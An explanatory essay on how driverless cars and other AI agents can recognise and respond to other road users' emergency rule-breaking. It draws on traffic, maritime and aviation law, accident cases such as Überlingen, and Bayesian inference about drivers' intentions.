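# How AI agents should recognise and respond to other agents' emergency improvisation

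## What emergency improvisation is and why it is hard to answer

Emergency improvisation is an unplanned breach of a rule or convention to prevent serious harm. A driver who swerves onto the wrong side of the road to miss a child is improvising. So is a father who rushes his injured daughter to hospital in his own car, with the horn sounding and the hazard lights on. The improvising agent is the person or machine that breaks the rule, and the responding agent is the AI system that must react. The responding agent here is usually a driverless car, because driving has by far the most evidence, but automated ships and aircraft, hospital robots and software agents face the same problem.

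The example used throughout is a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h along a straight two-lane road while another car approaches at the same speed. When the two are 80 m apart, the oncoming car crosses the centre line. The gap closes at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m per second, so if neither car changes speed or course they meet in about 2.9 seconds. If the driverless car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², which a dry road allows, it stops in about 1.7 seconds and 12 m. An oncoming car that keeps its speed then reaches it about 4.9 seconds after crossing the line. Braking therefore adds about two seconds but leaves the driverless car stationary in the other car's path.

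People find this situation hard too. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put drivers in a simulator and had an oncoming car steer into their lane. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), which presents a computer model of such drivers, reports that most took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to begin braking or steering. That is longer than the entire two-car example, but the comparison is loose because the simulator clock started when the oncoming car began to steer, not when it crossed the line, and people react faster when a conflict is more urgent.

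### What the crossing may mean

The oncoming driver may be avoiding a hazard that the driverless car cannot see, such as a child or a fallen load. But she may also be distracted, drunk, asleep or ill, or she may have misjudged an overtaking manoeuvre. She may be driving a priority vehicle (an ambulance, fire engine or police car that the law exempts from some traffic rules on an urgent call). Or she may be bluffing, counting on the driverless car to give way so that she can get round a parked van first.

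Only the first of these is clearly emergency improvisation. The definition depends on what the driver is trying to do, so a driver who swerves to avoid a plastic bag that she mistakes for a dog is still improvising. A driver who overtakes badly is not improvising, but the categories can overlap. If she sees that she cannot get back into her lane and heads for the far verge, she has begun to improvise her way out of her own mistake.

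There is good evidence that the alternatives, innocent or not, are common enough to matter. *Contributing Factors to Run-off-road Crashes and Near-crashes* (McLaughlin, Hankey and colleagues, 2009) examined recordings of everyday driving and found that distraction was the most frequent contributing factor. Other factors included fatigue or impairment, low friction and another vehicle's encroachment, so the same kind of departure sometimes came from a lapse and sometimes from an attempt to avoid somebody else. These drivers left the road but did not necessarily cross a centre line. A systematic review, *The effects of sleep loss on young drivers' performance*, reports that losing three hours of sleep was enough to increase lane crossings in a 30-minute simulated drive. Sudden illness is rarer and worse, and an unconscious driver will not steer back, however clearly the driverless car signals.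 *Factors Influencing Multi-vehicle Collisions Following Sudden Fatal Health Problems in Drivers*, a Japanese study, covers 68 real collisions, and in 37% of them the speed at impact was above 40 km/h.

Drivers can easily misjudge whether it is safe to overtake. In a simulator experiment reported in *In the driver's mind* (2024), participants had to decide whether to pass the car ahead while an oncoming vehicle was 240 or 280 m away and 6 or 10 seconds from reaching them. A driver who misjudges this badly can still be in the opposing lane when the oncoming vehicle is 80 m away.

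At the moment of crossing, the driverless car can measure the other car's position, speed and angle, but these may fit all five explanations. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025), which uses a language model to select evasive manoeuvres, defines a conflict with an oncoming vehicle by the movement alone: one vehicle crosses into the opposing lane "for any reason". That definition is sensible for classifying conflicts, but it does not help much in predicting the next two seconds, because what the other car does next depends on why it crossed. A driver who has dodged a child wants to return to her own lane as soon as she is past, a sleeping driver keeps going, and an overtaking driver accelerates and looks for a gap.

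Crash records provide limited evidence of what drivers do after crossing the centre line. In *Residual Crashes and Injured Occupants with Lane Departure Prevention Systems*, Riexinger (2021) used data recorders in American cars to reconstruct head-on crashes in which one vehicle had drifted across the line. Of the 61 encroaching drivers with braking data, 29 braked. Only ten had steering data, and five of those steered, all back towards their own lane. The drivers they hit braked more often, in 76 of 95 cases, but were less consistent in their steering. Of the 13 who steered, eight went right and five went left, into the lane to which the encroaching car would be trying to return. The steering samples are very small, and crash records leave out drivers who got back in time. Because Riexinger selected vehicles that had drifted, the figures also cannot show how often drivers cross deliberately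 to avoid something.

### Unusual but authorised

Some conduct that looks improvised is standard procedure. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave across the lanes with their emergency lights on to slow or stop the traffic behind them. The Utah Highway Patrol, in *Traffic Slow Downs*, assures motorists that the swerving trooper "isn't a drunk driver" and lists the usual purposes: clearing debris, letting construction vehicles onto a busy highway, and making room for a visiting dignitary, which involves no emergency. Sergeant Brian Pennings of the California Highway Patrol explains in ABC30's *Know the Road with the CHP* that the weaving slows traffic to a safe speed before it reaches a hazard.

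A traffic break differs in practice because drivers have instructions for responding to it. Utah tells them to slow down, stay behind the trooper and wait until the lights go off or the patrol car pulls aside. A developer can program these instructions into a driverless car in advance, so the car has to recognise the procedure but doesn't have to guess the trooper's motives. With the oncoming car at 80 m, the driver's motive does matter, because it affects where she will steer next. People still get traffic breaks wrong. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, describes confused motorists and a video in which a following car nearly runs into the patrol car.

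### Why rules help strangers

A norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that agents expect one another to follow. A convention is a norm that would work just as well if it were different, as long as everyone followed the same one. Driving on the right is no better than driving on the left, but mixing the two would cause crashes. Because drivers share this convention, two strangers can pass a metre or two apart at a closing speed of 100 km/h without either knowing where the other is going or what she wants.

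Without the norm, each driver would need a good deal of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent. People do use this ability on the road, along with many others. *Explaining human interactions on the road* links their behaviour in traffic to many cognitive mechanisms and notes that much about it remains unknown. Drivers can skip most of this reasoning while everyone follows the norms, but they need it when somebody breaks one.

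Assuming that other drivers will follow norms makes ordinary driving workable but delays the reaction to a driver who breaks them, as a model built by Schumann and colleagues shows. The model generates many possible paths for the other car and gives more weight to those that respect the norms, such as staying in lane. If the other car breaks a norm, the model relaxes the assumption for that car. Without the assumption, the model became "unrealistically conservative" in ordinary traffic, because it had to plan for every physically possible path. But in a test where a car turned into the model's lane without yielding, the version without the assumption avoided a collision nearly every time. It reacted sooner than the full model, which lost time by assuming the other car would stop.

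### Noticing, inferring, choosing

A responding agent must notice that another agent has departed from the norm, infer why, and choose a response. It can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, a motorist who comes upon a traffic break may immediately notice the trooper weaving, wrongly conclude that the trooper is drunk, and still respond correctly by hanging back.

Tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, show how a machine can fail after the noticing is largely done for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran it through simulated encounters in which an oncoming vehicle encroached on its lane. It collided in 71% of them. The researchers had bypassed its perception software and supplied the true positions of the surrounding vehicles, so poor eyesight was not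 the trouble. (Autoware may well lag behind commercial systems, as the researchers acknowledge, and the figure should not be read across to driverless taxis.)

Two other incidents from the same tests point to different faults. In one, Autoware had a green light but stopped in the middle of the junction because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. This was a failure of inference, since Autoware detected the car correctly but predicted a violation without good reason. Its prediction software took no account of traffic lights. In the other, Autoware had right of way on a roundabout and did not slow for aggressive cars at the entries until they were already in its path. The choice of response seems to be at fault here, but Liu and colleagues tested the system from the outside, and a late prediction could cause the same crash.

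Human drivers can fail in the middle of the sequence too. In one version of the Leeds simulator study, the oncoming car headed straight for the participant at a shallow angle, and most participants hit it. Schumann and colleagues attribute this largely to uncertainty about where the car would go next. Their model crashed in 82.3% of its runs of this version. When it could consider ten times as many possible manoeuvres, the crash rate fell, but only to 51.6%.

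### What the responding agent can do

In the two-car example the driverless car has five broad options, some of which it can combine:

- Hold to the rules, which means going on doing what the ordinary rules prescribe: keep to the lane, at the same speed, and leave the other driver to correct herself.
- Protect itself, by braking or by keeping an escape route open. Johnson, Engström and Victor, in *The Field of Safe Motion*, offer a way to calculate whether a driver still has such an "out", given what others might foreseeably do.
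- Make way, or accommodate: change its own behaviour so that the other driver's manoeuvre can succeed, for instance by moving to the right-hand edge to leave her room to pass the child.
- Actively help, for instance by warning the traffic behind or stopping where it shields the child.
- Ask a human for guidance. This is realistic for a car that has already stopped at a confusing scene, and hopeless with 2.9 seconds left.

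Braking can belong to more than one of these, because it protects the driverless car's passengers and also gives an improvising driver more time to get back. Whether an action is self-protection or accommodation depends on whose manoeuvre it is meant to serve.

Accommodation can go wrong in two ways. False accommodation is making way for an agent that has no emergency, and missed accommodation is failing to make way for an agent that has one. The harm each does varies from case to case.

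The quickest response is not always the safest either. One variant of the Schumann model reacted as soon as it detected a change. When the oncoming car came only partly into its lane, this variant often braked to a standstill, could no longer move sideways, and was hit. Another variant treated its predictions as certain, steered left early and avoided every collision in the lane-crossing tests. Schumann and colleagues rightly discount that result, because the early swerve could have caused a crash if the oncoming car had turned back into its own lane.

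### Two positions

One view is that an AI agent should infer another agent's intention and accommodate it if the emergency seems real. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that weak reasoning now limits these systems more than weak sensing does. They want a car that sees a ball roll into the street to expect a child behind it. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe "rulebooks" that rank a driverless car's own rules, so that it may cross a line to avoid a collision. If the car may break a rule for a good reason, then to be consistent it should presumably allow that an oncoming driver may have a good reason too.

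The opposing view is that the AI agent should stay predictable, because an improvising driver plans around what she expects the driverless car to do. If she expects it to brake in its lane and it swerves left instead, it takes the space she was about to use. The car may also misread her motives, or read them too late. Yu and colleagues themselves regard the conflict between slow deliberation by language models and millisecond vehicle control as unresolved. Moving aside for anyone who crosses the line also rewards people for doing so.

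This last worry is serious, but it does not count only against accommodation, since Manas and colleagues warn that aggressive drivers may also exploit cars that follow the rules too strictly. Predictable behaviour can also lead to crashes, as Autoware's did at roundabouts. However, Autoware's needless stop at the green light resulted from expecting violations on poor evidence.

The two sides need not disagree about every case, because a good deal depends on how much time there is to respond. Schumann and colleagues point out that a driver can sometimes find out what another driver intends by sounding the horn, flashing the headlights or moving slightly to the right, and then watching what the other car does. A driverless car may have half a minute for this when the father driving to hospital is behind it. When the oncoming car is 80 m away, it has to start with a response that is tolerable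 under several explanations, and revise it if the other driver starts to turn back.

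## What law and accident reports say about others who break the rules in an emergency

Ships' crews already have a written rule for starting with one response and changing it as another vessel's conduct becomes clearer. It is in the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, a 1972 treaty that *Navigation Rules* (2022), from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, prints in full. Road and air law mostly cover one part of the problem at a time. Some provisions exempt the driver or pilot who is improvising from the rules, others require everyone else to make way, and courts decide later who was to blame.

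### At sea

Rule 2(b) requires crews to consider any special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". This exception is narrow, but under Rule 2(a) following the rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution the circumstances called for, so a captain who could have avoided a collision cannot simply plead that he had priority.

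Rule 17 deals with the vessel that meets a rule-breaker. Suppose two ships under engine power are on crossing courses and may collide. The one that has the other on her starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and is the "give-way" vessel. The other is the "stand-on" vessel. The UK Supreme Court has described these crossing rules as "of cardinal importance to the safety of navigation". The stand-on vessel's duty changes as the danger grows:

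1. She must keep her course and speed. This makes it easy for the give-way vessel to avoid her, whereas a collision could result if both changed course, as Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains.
2. She may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action. If circumstances allow, she must not turn to port (left) for a vessel on her own port side. The give-way vessel may still make a late turn to starboard, and the two would then be turning towards each other.
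3. She must act once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. She then has to take whatever action will best help to avoid it.

The stand-on crew don't need to know why the other ship has failed to give way. They may act because of what it is doing, and they must act when the ships are too close "from any cause". Their duty is the same whether the other ship's helmsman is drunk, its rudder is jammed or it is swerving around a swimmer.

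The right manoeuvre still depends partly on what the other crew intends, and the regulations give crews ways to find out more. Under Rule 8(e), a vessel must slow down or stop if she needs more time to assess the situation. In a narrow channel, a crew in doubt about a crossing vessel's intention can sound at least five short blasts on the whistle. Drivers have no equivalent, because a car horn can mean anything from a warning to annoyance.

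Rule 17 is hard to program because it contains no distances. An experienced officer judges when the other ship's inaction has become "apparent", but an automated ship needs a threshold. Researchers had to choose their own thresholds for the ship experiments described in a later section.

The time available is also very different. In the two-car example, the driverless car must start braking within about 1.6 seconds to be stationary when the oncoming car arrives, assuming that car keeps its speed. All three steps would have to fit into that time. Holding course for the first second out of respect for the other driver's planning would make little sense, because braking in lane is itself fairly predictable.

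The sea rules are simpler for a head-on meeting, however. Under Rule 14, both power-driven vessels turn to starboard, so neither crew has to guess which way the other will go. A crew in doubt about whether the meeting is head-on must assume that it is. Riexinger's crash records suggest that drivers have no equally firm habit when someone crosses the centre line, since they did not all steer the same way.

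### In the air

American aviation law gives an improvising pilot more freedom. Under 14 CFR 91.3(b), in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a pilot facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any of the general operating and flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". She does not need permission, but the FAA, the US aviation regulator, can ask her for a written report afterwards. If she has departed from an air traffic control clearance, the FAA also requires her to notify controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance. eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives the remote pilot of a drone a similar emergency power.

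Section 91.113(c), in eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, requires all other pilots, even those flying balloons, to give way to an aircraft in distress. Balloons otherwise have right of way over every other category of aircraft. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless well clear of it. Yodice, in *Legal Briefing*, a column for private pilots, argues that pilots need training in giving this leeway, but concedes that it is not easy to say what counts as an emergency.

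A pilot in trouble usually declares an emergency, with a "Mayday" call or a transponder code that controllers see on their screens, so other pilots do not have to infer distress from an odd flight path. This depends on crews making honest declarations and having time to make them.

The right-of-way rules also address bluffing, though in landings rather than emergencies. An aircraft on final approach has priority over others in flight. When two aircraft are approaching to land, the lower one goes first, but its pilot must not use that priority to cut in front of an aircraft already on final approach. Lawmakers kept the priority even though some pilots might abuse it, and prohibited the abuse.

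### On the road

Under section 11(3) of Germany's road traffic regulations, a driver who has priority, or who could otherwise lawfully continue, must give way when the traffic situation requires it. This duty applies even if the other driver is in the wrong, and whether or not there is an emergency. In the two-car example, having the lane to itself is therefore no defence for the driverless car if it carries on.

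Under the same subsection, a driver may rely on another giving way only if the two have reached an understanding. This is harder with a driverless car, which cannot nod or wave her through. If it just slows down, she may not know whether it is yielding to her or braking for something else.

German courts also apply a "principle of trust", under which drivers may normally assume that others will obey the rules until there are signs that they won't. The principle doesn't specify how strong those signs have to be. Drivers can rely on it less around children and frail older people. It resembles the norm assumption in the model by Schumann and colleagues.

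Duties towards priority vehicles are more definite. When a German emergency vehicle uses its blue light and siren together, all other road users must clear a path immediately. Spain's traffic regulation (BOE, 2003) requires drivers who notice the special signals to let the vehicle pass, normally by moving right and if necessary by stopping. It also requires the emergency driver to check, before she goes through a red light or ahead of traffic that has priority at a junction, that no pedestrian is at risk and that other drivers have stopped or are about to let her through.

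Spain recently made one way of accommodating priority vehicles a fixed procedure. BOE's *Real Decreto 518/2026, de 24 de junio* (2026) requires drivers in stationary or walking-pace motorway traffic to leave an "emergency corridor" when such a vehicle approaches. On two lanes the corridor runs between them, and on three or more it runs between the leftmost lane and the one beside it. The decree took effect on 1 October 2026, with some exceptions, according to Priego Digital, a local news site. Germany has a similar rule. A developer can program an agent in advance to form such a corridor, much like the response to a traffic break, although signals do change. In 2025, for example, the flashing light police use to order a driver to stop changed from yellow to red, according to *Principales modificaciones del Reglamento General de Circulación* by CNAE, a publisher for Spanish driving schools.

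### Private cars on urgent journeys

The provision closest to the subject is Article 70 of the Spanish regulation, on non-priority vehicles in emergency service. It covers the father driving his daughter to hospital. It applies when especially serious circumstances force a driver, with no other means available, to do what a priority vehicle would normally do. The driver must try to alert others to the situation by sounding the horn intermittently and switching on the hazard lights, if the vehicle has them, or by waving a handkerchief or something similar. Other road users must then respond as they would to a priority vehicle.

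But the father must still obey the traffic rules, "above all at junctions", in the words of the Spanish text, so he may not run a red light and count on others to stop. Police officers can at any time demand that he justify the journey.

It makes sense for other drivers to react to the signal and for the police to check whether the emergency is real. A driverless car behind or ahead of the father would not need to see the child on the back seat. If he was only late for work, making way for him will usually have delayed the others by a few seconds, because he was supposed to be driving lawfully anyway.

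The signal is the weak point, because hazard lights can also mean a breakdown or the tail of a traffic jam, and an impatient driver can sound a horn. A machine would need to look for both together, repeated over some distance, in a car that is trying to get past. The handkerchief is harder to recognise, though perhaps rarer now. The 2026 decree left Article 70 unchanged but rewrote the duty it refers to, adding the emergency corridor. Taken literally, this seems to require drivers in a motorway jam to let the father through the corridor as well, although the corridor article mentions only priority vehicles.

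Article 70 does not help in the two-car example, because the oncoming driver has already broken a rule and had no time to signal with a handkerchief. Article 86 comes closer. If danger arises after a driver has begun to overtake, the driver she is passing must slow down. When she slows and so shows "unmistakable signs" of abandoning the manoeuvre, he no longer has to slow down if doing so would endanger traffic, but he must still help her return to her lane.

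In this overtaking case, the law does expect a driver to infer another driver's intentions, from a specific cue and in a situation with few possibilities. It also protects the overtaking driver, even though she may have caused the danger, because the immediate priority is to get her out of the opposing lane. She has her own duty to slow quickly and go back if she meets trouble, so an automated car can treat that as the lawful course while watching in case she does something else.

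### How courts judge improvisers

In American negligence law, the sudden emergency doctrine applies when somebody faces an unexpected danger that she did not create and has little time to think. The court asks whether she acted as a reasonable person might have under that pressure. She can escape liability even if, with hindsight, another manoeuvre would have been better. For example, a driver who damages a fence when she swerves onto the verge to miss a child will probably benefit from the doctrine. She is unlikely to benefit if she had to swerve because she overtook on a blind bend, since her own negligence caused the emergency.

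Many lawyers doubt that the sudden emergency doctrine adds anything, because reasonable care already depends on the circumstances, including any emergency. Mississippi's Supreme Court abolished it as a separate doctrine in 1980. In *Lyons v. Midnight Sun Transportation Services* (1996), the Alaska Supreme Court discouraged judges from giving juries a special instruction about it. In that case, which resembles the two-car problem on a small scale, a van pulled out of a car park in front of a truck, and the truck's driver braked and steered left. The van kept moving into the road, and the truck hit it, killing the van's driver. Steering left would have been a better choice if the van had stopped.

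The doctrine is therefore of limited use to a responding agent. It excuses reasonable mistakes afterwards but does not identify the right manoeuvre. It also depends partly on who caused the emergency, which the driverless car often cannot know and does not need to know in order to brake. I doubt that the car's developer should benefit from the doctrine either, because it makes allowance for people who have no time to reflect, and the developer may have had years to consider what the car should do when somebody crosses the line.

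### What regulators require of automated vehicles

The United Nations' first binding regulation on automated driving, Regulation No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Its central requirement is that an active system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the system can safely avoid a collision without causing another, it must do so, even when another driver is at fault.

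For a slower car that cuts in, the regulation makes this precise. The system must avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision, at the moment of intrusion, is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The fraction is the margin needed to lose that difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. If the automated car is 50 km/h faster, the threshold is about 1.5 seconds, or 21 m. Closer than that, the system must still reduce the danger but does not have to achieve the impossible.

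The formula depends only on movement, so a driver who cuts in to avoid a fallen ladder gets the same response as one who cuts in out of impatience. That works well for a car moving in the same direction, because braking is nearly always right. It does not settle the two-car example, which the regulation does not cover because it restricts these systems to roads with a physical barrier between opposing directions. A UN working party has since drafted a much broader regulation for automated driving systems, which uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard.

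Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same yardstick. Ministers must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle must also be able to travel "safely" and "legally", and the Act defines the latter as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. That wording seems to leave room for an occasional justified breach by the automated vehicle itself. The Act has no separate provision on responding to other people's breaches, so the answer has to come from what a careful and competent driver would do. (California and Texas have more specific rules for robotaxis, which belong with the record of those services.)

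The standard is reasonable but vague on the point that matters here. Most drivers crashed in the shallow-angle version of the Leeds study. If an automated vehicle also crashed in that situation, it is unclear whether a regulator should consider its driving competent or expect it to do better.

### When automated vehicles may break rules themselves

A driverless car may need to break a rule to accommodate someone, for instance by mounting the kerb to let an ambulance through. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examine how the law could allow this. They draw on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had 178 respondents and covered speeding and driving onto the pavement.

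Most respondents accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority accepted it at low speed for an emergency vehicle, and about a third to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it because of the danger to pedestrians, particularly children and people with disabilities. Some respondents would let a vehicle speed briefly to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives, with suggested limits of 5 or 10 seconds. Others said that a vehicle that needs to speed to overtake should not have started overtaking.

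Under British law, a human driver who drives on a footpath has a defence if she can prove that she did so to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Reed and colleagues point out that an automated vehicle could use such an exception only if it could tell that it was in an emergency. They doubt that programmers could list every qualifying situation in advance, or that a system could learn the underlying values from examples of driving.

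As an alternative, Reed and colleagues propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of how good or bad different outcomes and actions are. Legislators would approve it after public consultation, and the vehicle would choose the action with the highest score. For example, it might mount an empty pavement at walking pace to let an ambulance pass, but refuse if a pedestrian is close. The researchers see difficulties in using the function only in exceptional situations, because someone would first have to define those situations.

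Their case for public control is persuasive; manufacturers should not decide privately how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable to let an ambulance through. Their doubts about machine learning are less well founded now, because the language-model systems that Yu and colleagues survey can reason about scenes that nobody listed in advance. But neither approach removes the uncertainty about other people. To score a swerve to the left, the vehicle still has to estimate how likely the oncoming driver is to turn back, and a democratically approved function doesn't provide that estimate.

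Breaking the rules can also make a car less predictable, and Reed and colleagues consider predictability essential. They cite a study by Goodall in which other vehicles struck automated vehicles from behind 4.8 times as often as they struck human-driven ones. Goodall thinks where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions probably contributed. A car that breaks the rules whenever it calculates that it should may be safer in each case but still surprise the driver behind.

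### Mann Gulch, 1949

Accident investigations show what happens when people must interpret each other's behaviour under real pressure. But the recorded cases are unrepresentative, because investigators study disasters and journalists report remarkable rescues, while successful everyday improvisation usually leaves no record.

On 5 August 1949, 16 men were fighting a wildfire in Mann Gulch, Montana, when it spread towards them and forced them to run up a steep, grassy slope. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that they would not outrun it. He lit a fire in the grass ahead and called the men into the patch it had burned, where the main fire would have little fuel. Nobody joined him. Dodge lay down in the ashes and survived. Two of the crew escaped over the ridge, and the other 13 died.

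Dodge's escape fire was an emergency improvisation that was unusually hard to understand. His crew had not learned the technique, and he lit the fire in front of men who were already running from one. Robert Sallee, one of the survivors, later recalled thinking that Dodge had gone mad. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), by the organisational theorist Karl Weick, argues that the crew had by then stopped functioning as a group, partly because an order to drop their tools had undermined their sense of what they were there to do.

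Training would have been a more reliable remedy than expecting the men to trust their foreman or read his intentions better. They had seconds to work out an idea that was new to them, and the two who ignored him and reached the ridge also lived. Once a crew knows what an escape fire is, a burning patch and a shout are enough, and nobody has to reconstruct the foreman's reasoning.

With only three survivors, investigators could not establish how many of the dead did not hear Dodge, how many heard but did not understand him, and how many understood but thought running was safer. A responding agent would need better hearing to avoid the first failure, better inference to avoid the second, and better judgement of the odds to avoid the third.

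### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the systems issued those instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

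Each crew was obeying an authority it had reason to trust, not improvising. The controller did not know what instructions the systems had given, and he repeated his own instruction to descend. The 2004 report by Germany's accident investigation bureau criticised the late warning and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against their system's instruction. It also found that the international rules on such systems were incomplete and partly contradictory.

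The Überlingen collision is strong evidence that following a rule is safe only if the other party follows a compatible one. The two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems had coordinated their instructions, but avoiding a collision this way depended on both crews following them. The Boeing's crew had no good reason to expect the other crew to do the opposite of what its system instructed, and little time to find out.

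The international authorities responded mainly by strengthening the shared rule. Pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also improved the software. Version 7.1 is better at detecting that two aircraft are still converging vertically despite its instructions, and can then reverse those instructions without determining why a crew is disobeying. Its initial instructions assume that both crews will cooperate, much as the stand-on vessel under Rule 17 relies on the other vessel to cooperate until that vessel's movements show that it is not doing so.

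One collision cannot show how often following the controller would have been the better choice, or how many collisions the systems had already prevented. Aviation also has advantages over roads, since aircraft exchange data automatically and there are few possible instructions. A driverless car and an oncoming human driver cannot exchange data this way.

### The motorway rescue, 2017

In February 2017 a driver on the A9 motorway near Munich noticed a car drifting against the crash barrier. As he pulled alongside, he saw that the man at the wheel was unconscious. He moved in front, slowed until the other car ran into the back of his, and braked until both cars stopped. The unconscious man, who had apparently had a stroke, survived.

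The rescuer judged the situation correctly by looking at the driver. The drifting alone could have meant that the driver was drunk or on the phone. The rescuer also had time to watch before acting, since the two cars were travelling in the same direction. A driverless car with cameras could in principle gather the same evidence, but to copy the rescue it would have to cause a collision deliberately, which is hard to reconcile with rules written to prevent collisions.

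Drivers behind the rescue would have seen one car overtake another, pull in close and brake for no visible reason, which is also how an aggressive driver or a fraudster staging an insurance claim might behave. A driverless car following them would not have needed to know the reason at first, because slowing down and leaving a large gap is right in all three cases. It would have needed to recognise the rescue only if it were to do more, such as warn the traffic behind or call an ambulance.

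The case is weak evidence that such manoeuvres are wise. It became famous because it worked, and press accounts do not give the speeds and distances needed to judge how close it came to failing. If the unconscious man's car had slid off the rescuer's bumper into the next lane, the same decision might have led to a collision that was recorded as an ordinary crash.

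## Working out why another agent has broken a rule

The rescuer on the A9 could look across at the other driver and see that he was unconscious. A driverless car facing an oncoming car 80 m away has much less information, mainly the other car's movements and what its own sensors and map show of the road. Inverse planning is a method for inferring the reasons behind movements. Ordinary planning works out which actions make sense given a goal and some beliefs, and inverse planning works backwards from the actions to the goals and beliefs that would have made them sensible. People do this all the time, for instance when they see a woman sprint towards a bus stop and conclude that she wants to catch the bus.

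### Bayes' rule and the two-car example

The reason for the other driver's deviation is a hidden variable. The driverless car cannot observe it, but it affects things that the car can observe. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a reason r and an observed action a,

P(r | a) = P(a | r) × P(r) / Σ P(a | r′) × P(r′).

P(r) is the prior, the probability of the reason before the car takes the action into account. P(a | r) is the likelihood, the probability of the action if r were the true reason. P(r | a) is the posterior, the probability of the reason given the action. The denominator sums over every reason on the list so that the posteriors add up to 1.

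Suppose the oncoming driver brakes hard and steers sharply as she crosses the line. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

| Reason for crossing | Prior | Likelihood of hard braking with sharp steering | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a hazard | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.80 |
| Inattention | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| Misjudged overtaking | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.09 |

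Inattention is the most probable reason at first, but it ends up much less probable than hazard avoidance, because a driver avoiding a hazard is 12 times as likely to act this way as an inattentive one. If the car had instead drifted across at a shallow angle without braking, and the likelihoods of that were 0.02, 0.6 and 0.1, the same priors would give inattention a posterior of 0.92.

The result depends on the likelihoods, and 0.05 for inattention may be too low. In Riexinger's crash records, 29 of 61 drivers who had drifted across the line braked before impact. Many of them presumably looked up, saw the oncoming car and reacted. If the likelihood for inattention were 0.3, the posterior for hazard avoidance would fall from 0.80 to 0.51. The timing of the braking can help distinguish the two explanations, provided the software records it and not just "hard braking". A driver who is dodging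 a child will usually brake before or while she crosses the line, whereas a driver who was looking at her phone will brake afterwards.

Counting the same evidence twice is another easy mistake. A tenth of a second later, a new image from the car's camera shows the same braking and steering. If the software treats this image as independent evidence and applies the same likelihoods again, the posterior for hazard avoidance rises to 0.97, although the image adds almost no new information.

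### Poor priors for rare events

Emergency swerves are rare, so a developer has few examples from which to estimate the priors. But the driverless car makes this calculation only after the other car has crossed the line, so the developer needs to estimate only what share of crossings has each possible cause, not how often drivers cross. None of the crash and driving studies described earlier measured those shares.

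In the example, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. If only 5% of crossings were attempts to avoid a hazard, and the rest were split between inattention and overtaking in the same proportion as before, the posterior for hazard avoidance would be 0.33. With a prior of 1%, it would be 0.09. It passes one half when the prior is about 10%, so with these likelihoods the developer mainly needs to know whether the true share is well above or well below 10%. That is much easier to determine than the exact share, but it is still an open question.

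Local circumstances can also change the prior, and a fixed national average would ignore them. A slow lorry in the oncoming lane makes overtaking more likely, and a school letting out makes a child in the road more likely.

### When no explanation fits

The table leaves out bluffing drivers and priority vehicles, and nobody could list everything that might send a car across the line, such as a wasp on the driver's arm or a burst tyre. Bayes' rule does not reveal these gaps, because it only compares the listed explanations with one another. If the oncoming car did something very strange, such as weaving repeatedly across the line, each of the three likelihoods might be a hundredth of its value in the table. The posteriors would still be 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09. The observing car would therefore give a probability of 80% to an explanation that fits badly.

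The warning sign is the drop in the denominator from 0.225 to 0.00225. A simple remedy is to add "something else" to the list, with a small prior and a modest likelihood for any movement. If the prior is 0.05 and the likelihood is 0.02, "something else" has a posterior of less than 0.005 in the original case and about 0.32 in the strange one. The developer still has to guess the prior and the likelihood.

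A more systematic remedy comes from Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They begin with a common model in which people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ):

P(action) = exp(βQ(action)) / Σ exp(βQ(each available action)).

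Q is the value of the action to the person, including what she can do afterwards. For someone walking to a known destination, Q is the negative of the total distance she will cover if she takes this step and then goes straight there. β is the rationality coefficient. When β is 0, every action is equally probable and the model predicts nothing. When β is very large, the person almost always takes the best action.

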